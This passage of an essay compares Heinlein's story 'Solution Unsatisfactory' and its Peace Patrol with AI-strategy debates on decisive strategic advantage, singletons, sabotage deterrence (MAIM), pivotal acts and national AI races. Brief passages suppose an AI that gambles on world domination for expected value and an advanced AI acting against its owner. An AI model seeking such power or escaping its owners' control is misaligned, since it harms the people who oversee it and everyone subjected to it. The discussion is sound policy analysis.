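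Elsewhere Panshin overstates his case. He says that Manning told none of his superiors he was making the dust, but DeFries allows that Manning may have told the Chief of Staff in person. He also has Manning say that the dust must never be used, but it is Larner who says this, and he means that it must never be used again. Panshin finds it incredible that the Army would recall an officer with a bad heart, then suggests that Heinlein was writing out his own wish. The Navy had retired Heinlein with tuberculosis in 1934, and he kept hoping to return to duty. If that wish explains the recall, then the recall is not evidence against the narrator.

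One of DeFries's arguments is more damaging to his defense of Manning. He asks whether Manning would have got Congress out of Washington before a likely attack if he had dictatorial ambitions. Manning might well have, since an absent Congress could not debate the Peace Proclamation, and DeFries admits that he helped to arrange the adjournment. A suspicious reader may also wonder about the President's plane crash, which happens while Manning's Commission controls the world's aircraft. But the crash kills Manning's protector and puts his enemy in the White House, so a motive is hard to find.

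DeFries is partisan. He managed Manning's election campaign, and he says he is writing to show that there is another side to the story. But this doesn't show that he invents events, and nearly everything that incriminates Manning comes from DeFries. The case against the Patrol holds whether Manning was a reluctant guardian or a schemer, because the new President had no way to tell which he was and faced the same six bombers either way.

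### An American superweapon

In *War Stars*, the cultural historian H. Bruce Franklin traces a much older belief, that a miraculous new weapon will end war and bring victory to American ideals. He follows it from Robert Fulton's eighteenth-century submarine through the strategic bomber and the atomic bomb to Star Wars, the missile shield President Reagan proposed in 1983. According to Literal's outline of the book, Fulton said his submarine, torpedo and steam warship were defensive and would bring about an age without ignorance, poverty or war. Kirkus Reviews (1988) found Franklin's criticism heavy-handed, though he had more than two hundred novels and films to draw on.

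Half of "Solution Unsatisfactory" fits this pattern. Before Berlin, DeFries proposes a Pax Americana to stop "this war, and any other war", assuming that his country would never use its power for aggression. Later he thinks about the Mexican War, the Spanish-American War and Central America, and is less sure. Heinlein then gives the Americans their complete victory, which leads to bombers over the Capitol.

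Heinlein does not give up the old belief entirely. *"Starry-eyed internationalists" versus the Social Darwinists*, an essay on Heinlein's transnational governments, finds both internationalism and Social Darwinism in his work, and quotes Franklin's description of him as "a very representative American". Both are present in the Patrol, since Manning wants young men of every nation to guard the world because he does not trust their nations to vote on it.

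### Heinlein's later answers

McCray (2013) reports in *This is grim death* that Heinlein, in an argument over Reagan's missile shield, said "the problems of the next world war" had been his principal study since 1945. Just after Hiroshima, Heinlein wrote articles about atomic war for general readers but could not sell them. In one, "The Last Days of the United States", he argued, much as Manning does, that there was no defence against the new weapon and that it would not stay secret. His remedy was a world authority with the power to control it, which is closer to Larner's proposal than to Manning's.

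Heinlein returned to the Patrol in *Space Cadet* (1948), a novel for young readers. The Patrol, now interplanetary, keeps atomic bombs in orbit and trains cadets from many nations and planets to put peace above their homelands. A cadet on leave in Iowa has to face the possibility of bombing his home town, which his parents cannot take seriously. In this version the training works, and the Patrol has had the time for it that Manning lacked.

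In "The Long Watch" (1949), a Colonel Towers at the Patrol's base on the Moon decides that politicians cannot safely control the world and that the Patrol should. He plans to bomb a town or two to prove he is serious. His reasoning is close to Manning's, but this time Heinlein makes the colonel the villain. A junior bomb officer, John Dahlquist, shuts himself in with the bombs, breaks them up by hand and dies of the radiation. Heinlein's answer to who guards the guardians is the conscience of one of them, and it works because that man happens to have access to the bombs. In "Solution Unsatisfactory", as far as DeFries tells us, none of the six pilots over Washington thought of refusing.

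Vernor Vinge's novel *The Peace War* (1984) shows such guardians from the viewpoint of the people they rule. Rebels fight a Peace Authority that ended war with an irresistible force field and has suppressed technology ever since to stay in power.

In the 1980 foreword, which Baen prints before the story, Heinlein calls the solution "still unsatisfactory", and he did not say that his later Patrols had solved the problem. He had been right about the danger forty years earlier, but he writes that "being a real-life Cassandra is not happy-making". The comparison to Cassandra, who in Greek myth foretold disasters and whom nobody believed, suggests that he thought of the story as a warning about the weapon, though it does not settle what he thought of Manning.

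## The same argument in AI strategy

People who work on AI strategy ask what the first country or company to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, should do about everyone else. Some of them reason much as Manning does, but no well-known work in the field appears to cite "Solution Unsatisfactory", and there is no evidence that the story influenced them. They draw their nuclear lessons from history instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do this.

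### A parable that mentions Heinlein

The nearest thing to a link is *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen. It is set seventy years in the future in a large Western country called Nacirema, where a government project has produced a technology that could transform the economy. The government hurriedly uses an early prototype in a poor foreign country, and hundreds of thousands of people die. Experts think Nacirema's authoritarian rival will need at least another decade to copy the technology.

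A celebrated scientist on the project proposes threatening to destroy the rival unless it lets inspectors verify that it is not developing the technology. The politicians do little. The rival succeeds in half the expected time, and an arms race begins.

Gwern then reveals that all this happened seventy years ago. The technology is nuclear fission and the scientist is John von Neumann. The science fiction writers who predicted it include Heinlein, though Gwern does not say which stories he means. The lesson for AI is that politicians who did so little about a danger they had already seen will probably do no better with a new one.

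The parable's history is slightly off. A commenter, citing William Poundstone's book *Prisoner's Dilemma*, pointed out that von Neumann wanted a surprise attack and that Russell's ultimatum was meant to create a world government. The commenter could not find any prominent person who proposed a nuclear threat just to stop other countries from getting fission bombs. Manning's Peace Proclamation is closer to the parable's ultimatum than anything von Neumann proposed.

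Most of the argument under the parable is about enforcement. One critic said the United States would have needed inspectors in every research institution, in allied countries as well as hostile ones, and would forever have had to destroy anyone who openly defied it. Gwern replied that instead of watching everyone, inspectors could watch uranium ore, specialised equipment and the few experts in shaped explosives, and sample the air for nuclear material. This is a fair answer about uranium, though American air sampling detected the Soviet bomb only after the 1949 test.

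The commenters also argued about whether Stalin would have given in. One cited Saddam Hussein, who resisted inspections under threat and lost everything. Gwern answered that Saddam had good reason to think the Americans were bluffing, because they needed him as a counterweight to Iran, whereas Stalin would have had no such reason. But an ultimatum also fails when its target guesses wrong for sensible reasons. Stalin would have had other reasons for doubt, such as the small American stockpile and his own army's position in Europe. He might also have expected one concession to lead to another demand.

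### Bostrom's two terms

The usual terms for this kind of monopoly come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. His earlier essay "What is a Singleton?" defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

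In Heinlein's story, the dust gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, but a less secure one than Manning hopes, because the Eurasian Union has dust too. Nobody can resist the Americans once the Four-Days War is over. The Peace Patrol, under its Commission, is the singleton. Until February 1951, one could argue that the American government is still at the highest level, since Congress can abolish the Commission. Manning's bombers then put the Commission beyond the government's control.

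A singleton need not be a tyranny. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic as well as a dictatorship. In an online reading group on his book, recorded in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant imagined a superintelligent AI that lets human development continue and intervenes only to block catastrophes. The late President wanted something similar from the Patrol. But a singleton that rarely interferes may later do so more often, and by definition nobody is strong enough to stop it.

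Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* suggests that the United States could in theory have used its nuclear monopoly to create a singleton. Members of Grace's group disagreed. One thought the Americans could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another answered that the Soviet Union had survived losing huge territory and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities would not have crippled it. A third added that a government would probably refuse a gamble with equal chances of world domination and destruction, while an AI that cared only about the expected result might take it.

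Zweibelson (2023), writing from the U.S. Space Command, describes a "singleton paradox" in which an AI singleton might free the world from war, or start a war between those who have a singleton and those still trying to build one. In Heinlein's story, the peace follows the war.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Manning worries about what rivals will do once they have the dust. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), expect rivals to act earlier, while the decisive technology is still being built. They argue that a state close to superintelligence endangers every other state, because it may dominate them if it succeeds and may lose control of the AI if it fails. Rivals would therefore sabotage any bid for a "strategic monopoly". They might secretly corrupt a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, or, if that failed, bomb the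 data centre.

Hendrycks and his colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They think it is already the default and want governments to make it more stable. Governments could put data centres far from cities, allow inspections and make clear which projects would provoke an attack. They oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because nobody could hide one, and rivals would treat it as a threat.

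In Heinlein's story, this policy would have meant an attack on the Maryland laboratory in 1944. Nobody attacks it because nobody outside knows what it is making, whereas MAIM depends on rivals being able to see what others are developing.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) needs common knowledge. Each government must believe that the other takes superintelligence seriously, that it would try to stop a rival from building it, and that the attempt would either work or lead to total war. North Korea gambled correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting a nuclear bomb. Superintelligence is much harder to recognise than a bomb, and a government might prefer not to recognise it if the alternative is risking a war.

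Mowshowitz also doubts that limited sabotage would achieve much. Developers keep backups, human saboteurs will become less useful as AIs do more of the work, and missile strikes on data centres could easily start a full-scale war. He is not sure what a few months' delay would accomplish. It would greatly help a rival who was only a few months behind and could use the time to catch up, but it would not stop anyone for long.

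He thinks governments should have MAIM ready as an option, but he considers Hendrycks and his colleagues too confident that a race for monopoly would end in war. Countries have rarely launched preventive strikes, even when a strike would have made strategic sense. He doesn't conclude from this that an AI monopoly would be safe.

### Stopping everyone else

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others argue that the first team with a safe and powerful AI may have to use it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. They call this a pivotal act. The usual example is an AI that makes tiny machines to melt the world's GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on. The example is meant only to show how drastic the act would have to be, and nobody proposes it as a practical plan.

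Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objects that a company's intention to disable every competitor does harm long before anyone carries it out. Preparing to do so frightens other companies and governments, making them less likely to cooperate and more likely to hurry. He would rather have AI developers demonstrate worrying capabilities to influential outsiders and help governments regulate. If someone must be able to shut down dangerous computers in an emergency, he wants it to be a legitimate authority.

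Yudkowsky thinks this is a fairy tale. Governments had not even banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, and he told Critch to try to get that ban first, because it should be vastly simpler. Others on his side say that companies already have so many reasons to race that one more hardly matters. They also argue that one team acting alone is far more likely to succeed than all the major governments acting together, even allowing for the hostility the team would provoke.

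Critch is right that the preparations are part of the harm. Heinlein's Americans avoid some of that harm by keeping the dust secret, which would be much harder for an AI company with thousands of employees and customers. But if governments cannot act together, pointing out the harm of acting alone does not provide an alternative.

A team that carried out a successful pivotal act would also face Manning's problem. People would rebuild the chip factories, and every government would regard the team as an enemy. The team would have to defeat or win over those governments and then keep preventing new projects. *Narrow AI Nanny* describes a "Global AI Police" that watches the whole world for dangerous AI projects. Its most likely founder is the secret service of a nuclear superpower, using AI of limited scope to gain a decisive strategic advantage. This is perhaps the closest proposal in the field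 to the Peace Patrol.

Supporters of pivotal acts say the team should end the immediate danger and then hand the larger decisions to some process that does not make its own values permanent. Manning has similar hopes for his international Patrol. In both cases, the rest of the world has to trust that the promise will be kept.

Critch accepts that someone must have power of this kind. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he co-wrote, observes that human extinction can be prevented only if the power to prevent it exists somewhere, "whether centralized or decentralized". It leaves open who should hold that power.

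### A coalition of democracies

In 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a gentler way to gain a similar lead. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, delay its adversaries' access to them, and scale up quickly. It would use AI for "robust military superiority" and offer to share the benefits with any country that supported its strategy. Its opponents would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had at the end of the Cold War.

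Like Manning's plan, this one relies on getting ahead while there is time. But it has no one-week deadline, it offers other countries something in return, and several governments would share the lead. A rival that refuses loses the benefits and faces a stronger coalition, but does not automatically face an attack.

The physicist Max Tegmark calls the plan a delusion. In *The Hopium Wars* he distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either finishes. He calls the AI race a suicide race because he thinks people will learn to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before they learn to control it. AGI is AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. He argues that if the West races, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

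Tegmark wants countries to develop "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, and to forbid anything more powerful until its makers can give quantitative safety guarantees, as makers of jet engines must. He expects China and the United States to adopt such rules separately out of self-interest. Then, he writes, they could cooperate in "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" to do the same. So his plan also needs enforcers, though there would be two and each could check the other. Some readers objected that a good enough tool could help somebody build the forbidden kind.

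Amodei's plan is a reasonable bet for someone who expects to keep control of AI and so worries most about a dictatorship getting it first, but someone who expects to lose control has no reason to care which side finishes first. Some people on each side accept part of the other's argument. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, urges the "Free World" to win the race but warns that the winner would still face existential risks.

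Amodei has since put more weight on the danger from the winners. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he still wants to arm democracies with AI, but "carefully and within limits". He ranks them just below the Chinese Communist Party among possible abusers of AI, and also lists AI companies. He writes that democracies normally have safeguards against turning their armies on their own people, but AI needs so few operators that a government could get around those safeguards. The Decoder, reporting on the essay, summarises one of his concerns as too few "fingers on the button".

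Manning needs at least six pilots to threaten Washington. Any of them could refuse, as Dahlquist does in "The Long Watch". A dictator with autonomous weapons would not need to persuade any pilots.

### Where AI differs from the dust

Unlike the dust, which stays in its canisters until somebody drops it, an advanced AI might act against its owner, so possessing it is not the same as controlling it. This weakens the case for a monopoly, since even a perfectly trustworthy Manning could lose control of the AI.

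There is still a case for a single project, because fewer projects mean fewer chances of an accident. Suppose five careful projects each have an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control of their AI. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A single project would be safer if its own risk stayed below 41 per cent, but a project that has cut corners to win a race might well exceed that. Having only one project would also help less if the five careful projects used similar methods, because their failures would not be independent.

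AI also has many uses besides weapons. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* considers the possibility that AGI will be "intelligence on tap", an input that thousands of industries combine with their own tools. There would then be no single secret to guard, and no single place, like the prairie near Fort Riley, where every country could deliver its dangerous machines.

Hatz reports that critics of the nuclear comparison argue, among other things, that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private developers play a large part in it, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful for describing strategic problems and for learning which policies won't carry over. Export controls on chips, for example, follow the same reasoning as controls on uranium, but an AI model, unlike uranium, can be copied.

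AGI's effect on the balance of power is also uncertain. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a debate over whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive abilities in more hands. One country's monopoly on AGI might limit the spread of those abilities, but it could upset the nuclear balance further.

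Private companies, rather than a government laboratory, now lead in AI. In Grace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a company would need an abrupt and unexpected jump to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Even if its productivity rose a thousandfold, he said, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and somebody would be more likely to seize its assets than to submit to it. A company on the verge of sole control might therefore hand that control to its own government.

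### How long a lead lasts

Manning expected a monopoly of about ninety days, and the real American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. At the end of 2026, no AI company has a monopoly. Amodei ranks China second in AI capabilities, behind the United States, and thinks no other country is more likely to take the lead.

Secrecy would probably not extend a lead by much. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose work Hatz reviews, argues that an AI project guarded as tightly as the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos would still leak its key ideas. Rival teams would stay close behind, leaving the leader little time for safety research.

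A narrow lead also brings dangers. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. Spending on safety can raise the risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind the best public models. An international patrol could not easily take such a model out of use, because it would have to find every copy.

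A lead of a few months could still matter a great deal if progress is fast. Suppose the length of the tasks a leading model can complete doubles every four months. A rival six months behind can then handle tasks only about a third as long. If the leader's AI also speeds up the leader's research, the gap could grow.

Outsiders may not know how large the lead is, because the top companies have stronger models than they have released. A government deciding whether to sabotage a rival's project could misjudge it as badly as the Americans misjudged the German and Soviet bomb projects.
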